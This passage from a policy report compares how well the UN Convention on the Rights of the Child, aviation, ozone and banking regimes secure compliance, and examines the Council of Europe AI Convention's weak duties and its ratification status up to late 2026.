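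The clearest finding of a breach concerned a 17-year-old in care, known as X, and his seven-year-old sister. His care order said they should meet at least once a month. A children's hearing, the panel that decides such cases, then limited their contact to letters because it thought this was best for her. X had no right of appeal, so he asked the Court of Session to review the decision. In February 2026 the court ruled that the hearing had breached Article 3 by not considering his interests as well as hers (Hall, *Balancing Rights*, 2026). A new panel could consider both children's interests and still limit contact to letters.

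In a fourth case, an Edinburgh school had required a pupil to tell staff about two medical conditions before she could return from exclusion. An education tribunal found that this violated her rights, but the Upper Tribunal held on appeal that the education tribunal had no power to hear a claim based on the Convention alone. Together points out that the education tribunal is cheaper and friendlier to children than a court, so some breaches may now never reach a judge. Scottish ministers could widen the tribunal's powers by regulation.

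Hall's *What's Next for UNCRC Litigation in Scotland?* (2026) is more optimistic about the Act's reach than the Scottish Human Rights Commission. Hall concludes that the cases have extended the Act to decisions in which an authority has discretion, whatever the origin of its power. If that interpretation survives the Glasgow appeal, the gap will be much smaller than the Commission fears. Hall also notes that no court has yet used its power to strike down an Act of the Scottish Parliament. The parliament's own *Children (Withdrawal from Religious Education and Amendment of UNCRC Compatibility Duty) (Scotland) Act* (2026) sets out circumstances in which breaching the Convention duty is not unlawful.

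Early assessments describe changes in how officials work. Harris (2026), in *World Children’s Day, Incorporating the UNCRC*, reports that Highland Council considered children when it reorganised its bin collections. Iain Nisbet, an education lawyer quoted in Children in Scotland's *Two years on* (2026), said that the Act had given extra force to discussions with public bodies, such as those about support for deaf pupils who use sign language. He added that the Act relies on people challenging breaches. Harris, who directs Together, concedes that too many children feel no difference. Schools still push children out, and many children wait until a crisis for mental health care.

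Most of these assessments come from organisations that campaigned for the Act, so their admissions are more persuasive than their praise. None has a comparison group. Yuen's *External review of Scottish Government Child Rights and Wellbeing Impact Assessments (CRWIAs)* (2026) examined ten of the government's assessments of how its plans would affect children and set a baseline for judging later ones. The Scottish Government's *Annual Report on the Children's Rights Scheme* (2026), published on 2 December, covers progress on 41 commitments that ministers made themselves.

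### Who stands in the way

A state may fail to incorporate the Convention because it thinks its laws are good enough, as Sweden did in 2009, or because of constitutional obstacles, as in Scotland. Vilán (2018), in *The Domestic Incorporation of Human Rights Treaties*, adds organised lobbying by people who could lose money under a treaty or whose moral beliefs it could offend.

In Bolivia the opponents included working children. When legislators proposed a strict children's code in December 2013, members of a union of child workers marched through La Paz chanting "Long live child labor!" They argued that a ban would take away income their families needed or push them into hidden, more dangerous jobs, and that the state should improve working conditions instead. They met legislators and President Evo Morales. The 2014 code kept a minimum working age of fourteen but let children work for themselves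 from ten and for an employer from twelve. A supervisory committee of the International Labour Organization said the lower ages broke the organisation's treaty on the minimum working age. Bolivia's constitutional court struck them down in 2017.

To see whether this was typical, Vilán coded Latin American laws on child labour and child marriage from 1980 to 2016, including loopholes such as marriage with parental consent. She compared these laws with measures of the strength of rival groups, such as unions and employers, or women's organisations and religious groups. Strong opponents could delay or block laws that matched the treaties. She also examined a 1998 vote in Brazil on raising the minimum working age to sixteen. Legislators from areas that used child labour to grow crops such as sugar cane were less likely to support it, even after she allowed for party, ideology, economic development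 and the size of the rural population.

Vilán's measures of group strength are indirect, and sugar-cane regions may differ from others in ways she did not measure. The Brazilian proposal passed, so organised opponents do not always win. She chose these two subjects partly because an age limit is easy to check, but that also lets opponents see what they will lose. A vague duty to consider children's interests may pass more easily because nobody yet knows who will lose by it.

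### How national laws compare with the Convention

A state may have laws that match the Convention without ever incorporating it, or incorporate it and still have laws that fall short. *Assessing Compliance with the CRC* (Heymann, McNeill and Raub, 2014) tested directly whether national laws match the Convention. The team, at the World Policy Analysis Center, turned constitutions, labour laws and education policies into comparable indicators for the 191 UN members that were then parties. Two researchers coded each source independently. Data covered 145 to 189 countries, depending on the indicator.

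| Subject | Measure that fits the Convention | Share of states | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous work | Banned below 18, with no exceptions | 53% | 24% set a lower age and 21% allow exceptions |
| Primary school | Compulsory and free of tuition fees | 88% | 7% make it free but not compulsory |
| Secondary school | Free of tuition fees to the end | 76% | 59% of low-income states charge fees |
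| Disabled pupils | Can learn in the same classroom as others | 44% | 5% offer no special education in public schools |
| Free expression | Constitution guarantees it to children explicitly | 5% | 89% guarantee it only in general terms |

Some of the gaps do not breach the Convention. It requires free primary education, but for secondary school it mentions free education only as one appropriate measure. A general guarantee of free expression may also cover children without naming them. The gaps on hazardous work are harder to excuse. Article 32 protects every child from such work, but almost half of the states with data allowed some under-18s to do it or had no national minimum age.

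Heymann and colleagues also compared constitutions from before and after ratification. States adopted 81 constitutions in the year they ratified or later, and nine of these explicitly guaranteed children freedom of expression, compared with one of the 108 older constitutions. The Convention may have inspired some of these clauses, but recent constitutions also tend to list more rights of every kind. Even among the newer constitutions, 85% did not single out children.

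The indicators are more than a decade old and cover only the text of laws. A country gets full marks for banning hazardous work even if it has no labour inspectors. Heymann and colleagues found that data on implementation were almost entirely missing worldwide and called for household surveys to collect them.

### Better reasoning or better lives?

There is better evidence that incorporation improves how officials make decisions. In the Scottish sibling case, the authority had to consider a boy it had overlooked, and Hall argues that the courts now expect public bodies to reason and keep records more carefully whenever children are involved. But this evidence rests on a handful of judgments. Researchers could test the claim by taking a random sample of decisions from before and after July 2024, hiding the dates, and counting how many mentioned the child's interests in their reasons.

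There is no good evidence yet on whether incorporation improves children's lives. No evaluation of Norway, Sweden or Scotland appears to compare children's health, schooling or safety with what would have happened without it. The comparison by Polonko and colleagues found no less beating of children in countries that had put parts of the Convention into legislation, but those countries differed from the others in many other ways.

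Laws that ban something specific have slightly more evidence behind them. A 2013 cross-country comparison by Heymann, Raub and Cassola, cited by Vilán, linked bans on child labour to higher secondary school enrolment. Governments that ban child labour may also invest more in schools, so this evidence is not conclusive either. It fits the view of the interviewees in the twelve-country study, who thought the Convention worked best through domestic legislation because teachers and social workers follow domestic law.

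Scotland offers the best chance of separating the two effects. A researcher could compare school exclusions or waiting times for mental health care in Scotland and England, allowing for other Scottish policies such as its payment to low-income families. Because the Act does not cover every service, the researcher could also compare covered and uncovered services within Scotland over the same years. That could show whether incorporation improved decisions in the covered services without improving children's lives.

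Even a strong incorporation law applies to few of the companies that build AI. A Scottish council that used software to rank children for support might have to show that it had considered each child's interests. The Act can also cover a contractor doing public work, but not the private acts of a company that sells a companion chatbot to families. Westminster is responsible for the law on data protection and internet services, and it has not incorporated the Convention.

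## Do treaties with sanctions or technical rules work better?

A Scottish court can now order a council to remedy a breach of a child's rights, but no international body can order a government to do so under the Convention. Some other treaties let members punish one another, for example by closing a market or grounding an airline, and some replace broad duties with technical rules that inspectors can check. If those treaties change states' behaviour more reliably, the Convention's modest record may be due to its design rather than to a weakness of treaties in general.

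### Why states keep their promises

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most states intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments can refuse terms they dislike, and once a rule exists, following it takes less effort than making a new decision each time. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a lack of money or trained staff, or the time needed to make the changes a treaty requires. They think sanctions cost too much and work too rarely to be the main way to secure compliance, and they prefer clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help.

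The Convention is close to the kind of treaty they recommend, and some of its record fits their view. Djibouti's vaccination rates jumped when funding and midwives arrived, about a decade after the country joined, and Creamer and Simmons traced missing reports mainly to weak administrations.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because a treaty requires little of them. They call a treaty deep if it moves states far from what they would have done without it. A government that already planned to cut pollution by 10% will comply fully with a treaty requiring 10%, and nobody will need to threaten it. If the treaty required 40%, the same government would be tempted to cheat.

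Deeper treaties need stronger punishment to deter cheating. Suppose two countries agree to cut tariffs, and either could gain 3 units by cheating for a year before the other noticed. The other would then retaliate, and the cheat would lose 2 units a year. If governments value each later year at 90% of the one before, the cheat's loss is worth 1.8 units after one year of retaliation and 3.4 after two, so the threat of two years' retaliation would deter cheating. Now suppose the countries agree to deeper cuts, and the gain from cheating rises to 6 units. If the cheat still loses 2 units a year, retaliation has to last four years to outweigh the gain.

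Chayes and Chayes see a good compliance record as evidence that the cooperative approach works, while Downs and his co-authors would first ask how much the treaty demanded. The Convention demands little in some areas and a lot in others. Most states had already stopped executing people for crimes committed in childhood, so Article 37's ban on the practice required no change from them. But more than twenty years after the treaty came into force, almost half the states with data still fell short on hazardous work.

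### Reciprocity and verifiability

In the tariff example, each country keeps its promise partly because the other can withdraw its own. Human rights treaties mostly lack this reciprocity. If one government beats children in custody, its neighbour loses nothing directly and would gain nothing by beating children in return. In the calculation above, the loss from retaliation is then zero every year, so even a small gain from cheating outweighs it.

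Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend a treaty when another party seriously breaches it, except for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. A government therefore cannot lawfully drop its own protections in response to abuse elsewhere. Any consequences for breaking a rights treaty have to come from another source, and Simmons argued that they come from courts, voters and campaigners at home.

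Verifiability is how easily outsiders can tell whether a state has complied. A customs officer can look up a tariff in a published schedule, but finding out what happens in a police station requires getting inside. Without verification, even a state willing to retaliate doesn't know when to do so. Some of the Convention's rules are easy to verify, such as the minimum age for recruiting soldiers, so a treaty can have verifiability without reciprocity.

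AI rules could resemble either human rights treaties or trade agreements. A government that lets companion chatbots exploit children at home mostly harms its own citizens, so other governments have little reason to retaliate. An agreement between two governments to limit how powerful a model their companies may train is much more like a tariff agreement, because each government loses if the other cheats, though they would still need a way to check compliance.

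### Pooling 224 studies

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first attempt to pool the research on whether treaties work. Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, describes a ten-year project that searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to be combined. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

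The treaties covered six fields, and only those on trade and finance reliably achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some appeared to do harm.

The researchers also compared four treaty features meant to hold members to account: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), a complaints procedure, and enforcement. Poirier defined enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers that future treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" unless they concern trade or finance.

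That finding counts heavily against the Convention, which provides for reviews and complaints but not penalties. In the analysis, it was also the treaty associated with the most harmful effects.

Treaties negotiated among fewer states also tended to work better, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text each time they need another country's consent. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and no effect when they measured from its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations, through publicity and contact between officials, may change governments more than the law does afterwards.

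Governments may also act before they ratify. *Before ratification*, a study of trade agreements between richer and developing countries, found that the developing countries adopted car emission standards between signing and ratifying. They did so to win over groups in the partner country whose support the agreement needed. A study that measured change only from ratification onward would miss this. The Convention gave governments no such reason to act early, because no state's benefits depended on another state's parliament approving it.

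### Two treaties out of thirty-three

The advice on enforcement rests on little evidence. According to CTV News, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties and two of the five environmental ones had enforcement mechanisms, but none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the same counts, which total the 53 treaties Poirier mentioned.

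The finding that enforcement helps outside trade and finance therefore depends on comparing two environmental treaties with 31 others. Several studies may have examined each of the two, but that does not add new examples of enforcement. Anything else the two had in common could explain the difference. The sample included no rights treaties with enforcement, so concluding that penalties would make a rights treaty work is an extrapolation.

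The count of zero rights treaties with penalties is debatable. Down To Earth lists the European Convention on Human Rights among the treaties with negative results. That treaty has a court whose judgments bind governments and can award compensation, and the Council of Europe can expel a member, as it did Russia in 2022. If the convention was one of the 28, the researchers must have treated its court as a complaints procedure. Counting the court as enforcement instead would give the sample a rights treaty with penalties, and its reported results were negative.

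The definition of enforcement also changed during the project. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan published before the analysis, listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties as a way to enforce treaties. By that broader definition, the UN's rights treaties have some enforcement, because the Committee's reviews produce public criticism.

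Trade and finance treaties offer the fairest test, because nine had enforcement mechanisms and eleven did not. Poirier told Nautilus that the mechanisms made no difference and both kinds of treaty worked. Reciprocity is a likely reason, since a government that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs whether or not the treaty provides for a penalty. If so, most rights treaties lack partners with a reason to retaliate, and a sanctions clause would not change that.

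The success of trade and finance treaties may be partly a selection effect. The political scientist Jana von Stein raised this objection to Simmons's early work on the International Monetary Fund, arguing that the governments that promised not to restrict foreign payments were mostly those already able to keep the promise. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that the problem was real but that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. When they matched similar countries before comparing them, they got an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. But a pooled average includes many studies that did less to separate a treaty's effect from selection.

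The amount of data may also favour trade treaties. To combine studies of tariffs with studies of torture, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A small effect measured very precisely can have a higher Z-statistic than a large one measured roughly. Many trade studies use the flow between every pair of countries, which for 150 countries gives 22,350 one-way flows a year. A study of child labour in the same countries has at most 150 figures a year. Unless the pooling fully corrected for this difference, trade treaties will look more successful than rights treaties with equally large effects.

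### Does the Convention harm children?

The case against the Convention is that ratification was associated with lower scores based on Amnesty International's reports, worse human rights practices in general, no improvement in health and more child labour.

The health result is a lack of benefit, not harm, and it doesn't fit easily with the rise in vaccination that both Gauri and Reinbold found. The two human rights results rely on measures of how governments treat people of all ages. Researchers use Amnesty's annual reports to score each country for political imprisonment, torture and killings. We can learn little from these scores about clinics, schools or most of what the Convention covers.

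Timing makes them even harder to interpret. Most states joined within a few years of each other, so in a dataset that runs from the 1980s to the 2000s, the years after ratification are nearly the same as the years after the Cold War. That period included wars in Yugoslavia, Rwanda and several former Soviet republics. Unless a study compares countries within the same year, its estimate of the treaty's effect will also reflect those wars.

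Scores from different years may not be comparable. Christopher Fariss, a political scientist, argued in 2014 that the people who write human rights reports have raised their standards. They have more sources than in 1980, visit more places and count more kinds of treatment as abuse. Suppose a country's police beat 1,000 prisoners in 1985 and 500 in 2005, but the reports document only a few cases in 1985 and 100 in 2005. Scores based on these reports would get worse, although the beatings had halved.

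Fariss used a statistical model to estimate how much the standard had changed. The model combined the report-based scores with records of mass killings, which he assumed observers had counted in much the same way throughout. On the corrected scores, respect for human rights had improved since the early 1980s. In a later article, he found that ratifying human rights treaties was associated with better treatment of people, whereas studies using uncorrected scores had often found the opposite.

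David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement came from the model's assumptions. Mass killings had become rarer, and because Fariss treated that measure as consistent over time, his model had to attribute the flat scores for torture to a change in standards. But governments may kill fewer people and torture as many as before. Fariss defended the result in 2019, and the dispute continues. Scoring more reports cannot settle it, because the disagreement is about whether killings are a fair measure of other abuses.

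Comparing countries in the same year would remove this problem if standards tightened equally everywhere, but joining a treaty may itself bring scrutiny. Boyle and Kim found that ratification helped to draw in children's organisations, which also document abuse. A treaty that made violations easier to find would then appear to increase them. Child labour could also appear to rise if a government began to survey it only after joining.

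The child labour result is the most relevant to the Convention's purpose, but the best-known studies do not support it. Simmons found that child labour fell after ratification, and Boyle and Kim estimated an effect of almost exactly zero. The reported increase must therefore come from other work.

Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments join rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences. Earlier research had found this pattern for human rights treaties in general. Boyle and Kim looked for it in child rights treaties and concluded that states "were not ratifying child rights treaties to cover up" serious violations, because their main estimates all pointed towards a benefit, though they were not significant.

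A treaty's reputation can also depend on the outcome measured. Down To Earth names the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights as another treaty with negative results, but in Boyle and Kim's data its members did better on schooling and vaccination, whatever the cause.

The meta-analysis is still good evidence against optimism about rights treaties, since its 224 studies show no reliable sign that they do much on average. Its claim that the Convention increases child labour is weak and should not count for much against Simmons's opposite finding, which also rests on thin data.

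### What happens when trade penalties protect children

Governments have tried attaching child labour rules to treaties that have penalties. Poirier and Hoffman report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade reduced child labour, one of the largest benefits among all the treaties studied for social and civil outcomes. The agreement does not ban child labour, so the effect, if real, probably came through higher family income, which can let parents afford to keep children in school.

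*Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* compared regional trade agreements with and without child labour bans, using household surveys from 101 developing countries. Agreements without a ban reduced child employment and raised school enrolment, especially among 14- to 17-year-olds. Under agreements with a ban, more 14- to 17-year-olds worked and fewer children of all ages went to school.

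Employers' responses to penalties could explain this. A firm that risks a penalty for hiring a fifteen-year-old will offer lower wages to offset the risk, or will not hire at all, and the child moves to worse-paid work in the fields or the street. A family that depended on the wage may then need a second child to work. The Bolivian child workers who marched against a strict code in 2013 made a similar argument. Strict enforcement of a badly chosen rule can make things worse, and a penalty on a country's exports only indirectly affects the household that decides whether a child works.

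Penalties can also drive members away. Boyle and Kim cite research by Wade Cole showing that countries have generally avoided rights treaties with strong enforcement. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, required a state that missed its emissions target to make up the excess later, plus 30%. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. The Convention has 196 parties partly because its enforcement is weak.

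### Aviation: audits with a price

Civil aviation has both reciprocity and rules that inspectors can check. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which has 193 parties, set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that writes standards for pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance, runways and much else. A state that cannot meet a standard may opt out, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO of the difference. Under Article 33, other states must recognise its licences and airworthiness certificates only if its requirements are at least as strict as the minimum standards.

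Since 1999 ICAO has audited states' safety oversight. Auditors ask several hundred questions, such as whether the regulator has enough qualified inspectors, and publish the percentage answered satisfactorily. In the early 2020s the world average was a little under 70%. That is far from full compliance for a field with a reputation for strictness, though the questions assess regulators rather than aircraft.

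The penalties come mainly from other states. The United States rates foreign regulators against ICAO standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes to America. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexico changed its aviation law, with technical help from the American regulator, and regained its rating in September 2023. The European Union barred every Indonesian airline in 2007, readmitted a few from 2009 and lifted the remaining restrictions in 2018. In the last part of that period, Indonesia's audit score rose from about half to about four-fifths.

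Mexico recovered from its aviation downgrade in just over two years, while India took almost 24 years after joining the Convention to ban most child labour. The comparison favours aviation, since reforming one regulator is much easier than taking millions of children out of work. But a downgrade also costs airlines money within weeks, and they have lawyers, lobbyists and access to ministers to press for reform. Children who lose out under the Convention have none of these, which is why Simmons's theory needs campaigners to act for them.

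It is harder to show whether the audits save lives. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen for decades, but aircraft and navigation improved over the same years, and countries with good regulators tend to be richer. Aviation has much better compliance figures than the Convention, but the effect of its audits is similarly hard to prove.

### Ozone: money, a trade ban and a check from the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set dates for phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and aerosols. It has 198 parties, slightly more than the Convention, and they have eliminated about 98% of the controlled substances compared with 1990 levels.

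The Montreal Protocol offers support for both theories of compliance. Developing countries got an extra ten years and a fund that has since paid out more than four billion dollars, much as Chayes and Chayes would advise. The treaty also forbade members to trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost its suppliers and customers. The economist Scott Barrett considers this threat the key to the treaty's near-universal membership, which means that members have rarely had to carry it out.

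When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its Montreal Protocol deadline for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, the other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close the factories that made them. Production stopped at the end of 2000.

Downs and his colleagues would ask how much the Montreal Protocol required beyond what countries would have done anyway. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in CFCs were larger than the protocol required and looked like what countries would have done voluntarily. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and its largest producer, DuPont, was working on substitutes. Murdoch and Sandler's criticism is fair for the first few years, but it explains much less of the complete phase-out in poorer countries after 1990, which those countries had not planned before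 the treaty offered them money.

Governments report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, as they report their own record on children's rights, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Others traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. No instrument can check reports under the Convention this way. If a government undercounts beaten children, others will find out only if someone gets inside the institutions where the beatings happen.

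The Montreal Protocol's success has been difficult to repeat. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes how talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without agreement on the basics. Two researchers it quotes argue that most environmental treaties have not been effective. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes, whereas almost every industry uses plastic.

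### Banking: strong pressure without a treaty

Countries face pressure to follow the Basel banking rules, but not the legal obligation that usually comes with such pressure. In 1988 a committee of central bankers and supervisors from about a dozen rich countries agreed that international banks should hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the money a bank can lose before its depositors and lenders lose any. The committee has no legal authority, and its rules bind banks only when governments write them into national law, which more than 100 countries did.

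Pressure to adopt the Basel rules began before the agreement existed. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard and made clear that they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. Japan, whose banks were expanding in New York and London with much less capital, had good reason to agree to a common standard. Later, lenders, credit-rating agencies and the International Monetary Fund treated the Basel rules as a mark of sound supervision, which put pressure on countries outside the committee to adopt them.

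| Regime | Legally binding? | What outsiders can check | Who loses when a state falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Convention | Yes | State reports, laws and a few fixed age limits | The government's reputation |
| Civil aviation | Yes, with notified exceptions | Answers to several hundred audit questions | Airlines, which lose routes |
| Ozone | Yes | Yearly production and trade figures, and air samples | Producers, which lose trade |
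| Basel banking rules | No | Capital ratios and national rulebooks | Banks, through costlier borrowing and closed markets |

In this small comparison, whether a rule is legally binding predicts little about whether states comply. The Convention binds 196 parties but receives late reports, while an agreement with no legal force led to new banking law in half the world. In all three technical regimes, a group of companies loses money when their government fails to meet the standard. Three cases can't support a general conclusion, especially since people study these three because they are famous successes.

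Even in banking, pressure does not always work. The Basel committee grades its members' rulebooks, and in December 2014 it judged the European Union's "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU let banks hold less capital against loans to small firms. The EU kept the lower requirement. It is large enough to ignore a bad grade because nobody is going to shut out its banks. Most members also missed the January 2023 deadline for the committee's latest rules.

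A precise rule can also measure the wrong thing. In June 2007 British regulators approved the method that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, used to calculate its capital under the new version of the Basel rules. The bank looked so well capitalised that it raised its dividend by 30%. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. It was the first run on a British bank in well over a century. Northern Rock had funded long-term mortgages with short-term borrowing, and when the lenders stopped lending, it ran out of cash. The Basel rules had no minimum for cash until the committee added one after the crisis.

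## How much of this design does the new AI treaty copy?

The AI Convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, resembles the Convention on the Rights of the Child far more than it resembles the rules for aviation or ozone. It gives states broad duties, makes them report on what they have done and sets no penalty for failure. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation that is separate from the European Union and runs the European Court of Human Rights, adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. The treaty also departs from the older design in several places, most importantly by letting each government decide how firmly it applies to private companies.

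Eleven states from outside the organisation took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Australia, but China, India and all the African states did not. Any state could join the 1989 treaty, but a country that missed the AI talks can join the AI Convention only after it enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

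In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the European Union. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after its parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. No other signatory seems to have ratified by early December.

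The AI Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU has ratified but is not a member, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from members. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last required ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would not bind anyone until 1 April 2027.

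Some web pages misreport the treaty's status. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reported that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed it, and France is not among the signatories.

The United States signed the AI Convention on the first day but has not ratified it, and it has been in the same position on the Convention on the Rights of the Child since 1995. The AI Convention is gaining ratifications much more slowly than the older treaty, which got the twenty it needed to enter into force within ten months of its adoption. The AI Convention has one of the five it needs after two and a half years.

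Slow ratification is not necessarily a bad sign, because some governments, such as Switzerland's, change their law first. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify the AI Convention and is drafting a law to carry it out, with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Public consultation on the draft is due in spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from OFCOM, the federal communications office.

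The Swiss draft is the best evidence so far that the treaty can change national law, since Switzerland has no general AI statute. It also fits Poirier and Hoffman's finding that treaties have more effect around signing than after entry into force. But Swiss officials studied the EU's AI Act alongside the treaty before choosing their approach, and Switzerland might have regulated AI anyway because it sells so much to the EU.

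### Principles that create no new rights

Articles 7 to 13 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) set out principles for AI systems: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Most of these articles oblige each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can comply by keeping laws it already has. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is a guide to the text but not an authoritative interpretation, confirms this. It also accepts guidance, circulars and other measures without legal force as possible ways to comply.

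The duties also vary in strength. A party must take measures "to ensure" accountability and privacy, but only measures "to promote" reliability, as appropriate. For safe innovation, the treaty merely calls on governments to set up supervised testing environments.

The Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to privacy, but the AI Convention's privacy article relies on the national and international law that already applies to each party. Its drafters wrote that they did not intend to create new human rights or human rights obligations. If a country's privacy law is weak, the AI Convention adds a duty to apply that weak law to AI. For a state with strong laws, the treaty is a promise to keep doing what the state already does, which makes it shallow in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors.

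The AI treaty gives children one article, Article 18, which they share with people with disabilities. It obliges parties to "take due account" of both groups' specific needs and vulnerabilities, in accordance with domestic law and international obligations. That is a weaker test than the Convention's, which makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration". The drafters added the reference to domestic law with parties in mind that had not ratified the Convention. The United States is the only signatory of the AI treaty in that position.

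The drafters also took account of the Committee's General Comment No. 25 when they considered the risk that people will use AI to sexually abuse children. This is another small example of the comment's influence, although the treaty omits its ban on commercial profiling. Article 21 of the treaty leaves existing human rights obligations intact, so the Convention still binds its 196 parties in full.

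### Remedies and risk checks

The AI Convention is stronger on domestic remedies than the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which has no general article on them. The Committee later read the duty to provide remedies into that Convention. Article 14 of the AI Convention requires parties to make accessible and effective remedies available when AI leads to human rights violations, though only where their other international obligations already require remedies.

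The treaty also sets out what a remedy requires. If a city uses software to decide which families get a housing subsidy, it must document how the system works and is used. A family that is turned down must be able to get enough of that information to contest the decision, and must have an authority to complain to. Where AI significantly affects someone's rights, Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which the drafters thought should include human review. Parties must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine, where appropriate, so a chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice.

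These duties apply only when a system "significantly" affects human rights and has "substantially informed" the decision. Each party decides what those words mean. A government could say that the software's score did not substantially inform the refusal of the subsidy because the official only glanced at it, and the family would get nothing under Article 14.

Article 16, on risk and impact management, is the closest the treaty comes to a technical requirement. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and again after a major change. They should also take into account the views of people whose rights are at stake. The Convention has no similar requirement, and the Committee has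 asked for impact assessments only in non-binding documents.

The article does not set a threshold for acceptable risk. One government could keep a chatbot off the market for giving harmful advice in one of 1,000 test conversations, another could allow one that did so in fifty, and both would comply. Each party must also assess whether to ban uses of AI that *it* considers incompatible with human rights, so a government that sees no problem with scanning the faces of everyone at a protest does not have to consider banning it.

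### Each government chooses how to cover companies

Article 3 applies the treaty in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs the housing software. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies directly, or it can take "other appropriate measures". The drafters noted that this duty does not necessarily require new legislation and that voluntary measures can count.

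Only three signatories had made declarations by late October 2026. The declarations differ considerably, and the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces them in full.

- Norway declared in one sentence, when it signed, that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors.
- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name any.
- The EU will apply the principles and obligations to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and will do so through its AI Act. It added that other EU laws may also contribute.

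The EU's declaration looks the strongest because a detailed law with fines, the AI Act, backs it. The treaty did not cause that law, which dates from June 2024, before the EU signed the treaty. European Interest describes the treaty as a global baseline and EU law as a higher standard of protection. Compliance among companies in the EU should therefore be high, but the treaty's effect on them should be close to zero. The treaty would matter more if the EU later wanted to weaken the Act, but the treaty's terms are so flexible that a much weaker Act would probably still comply.

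Norway's declaration covers all private activity without tying it to a particular law. Its practical effect will depend on Norwegian legislation, and Norway plans to adopt the AI Act too because it belongs to the EU's wider single market. Ukraine's wording could lead to anything from a strict statute to an awareness campaign. The other eighteen signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, don't have to choose their approach to private activity until they ratify.

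Even Switzerland, which is writing a law, intends to rely partly on sector dialogues, industry standards and voluntary commitments. In October 2026 the communications office published a toolkit of ready-made passages for companies to use in their own AI codes of conduct. In February a government advisory board had discussed industry pledges and codes of ethics as ways to implement the treaty, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

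The choice over companies was controversial from the start. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members sit in national parliaments, welcomed the draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the campaigning research centre CAIDP, quotes the remark and warns of a significant loophole. Stoyanova's legal analysis, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. Press reports during the talks said that the United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies.

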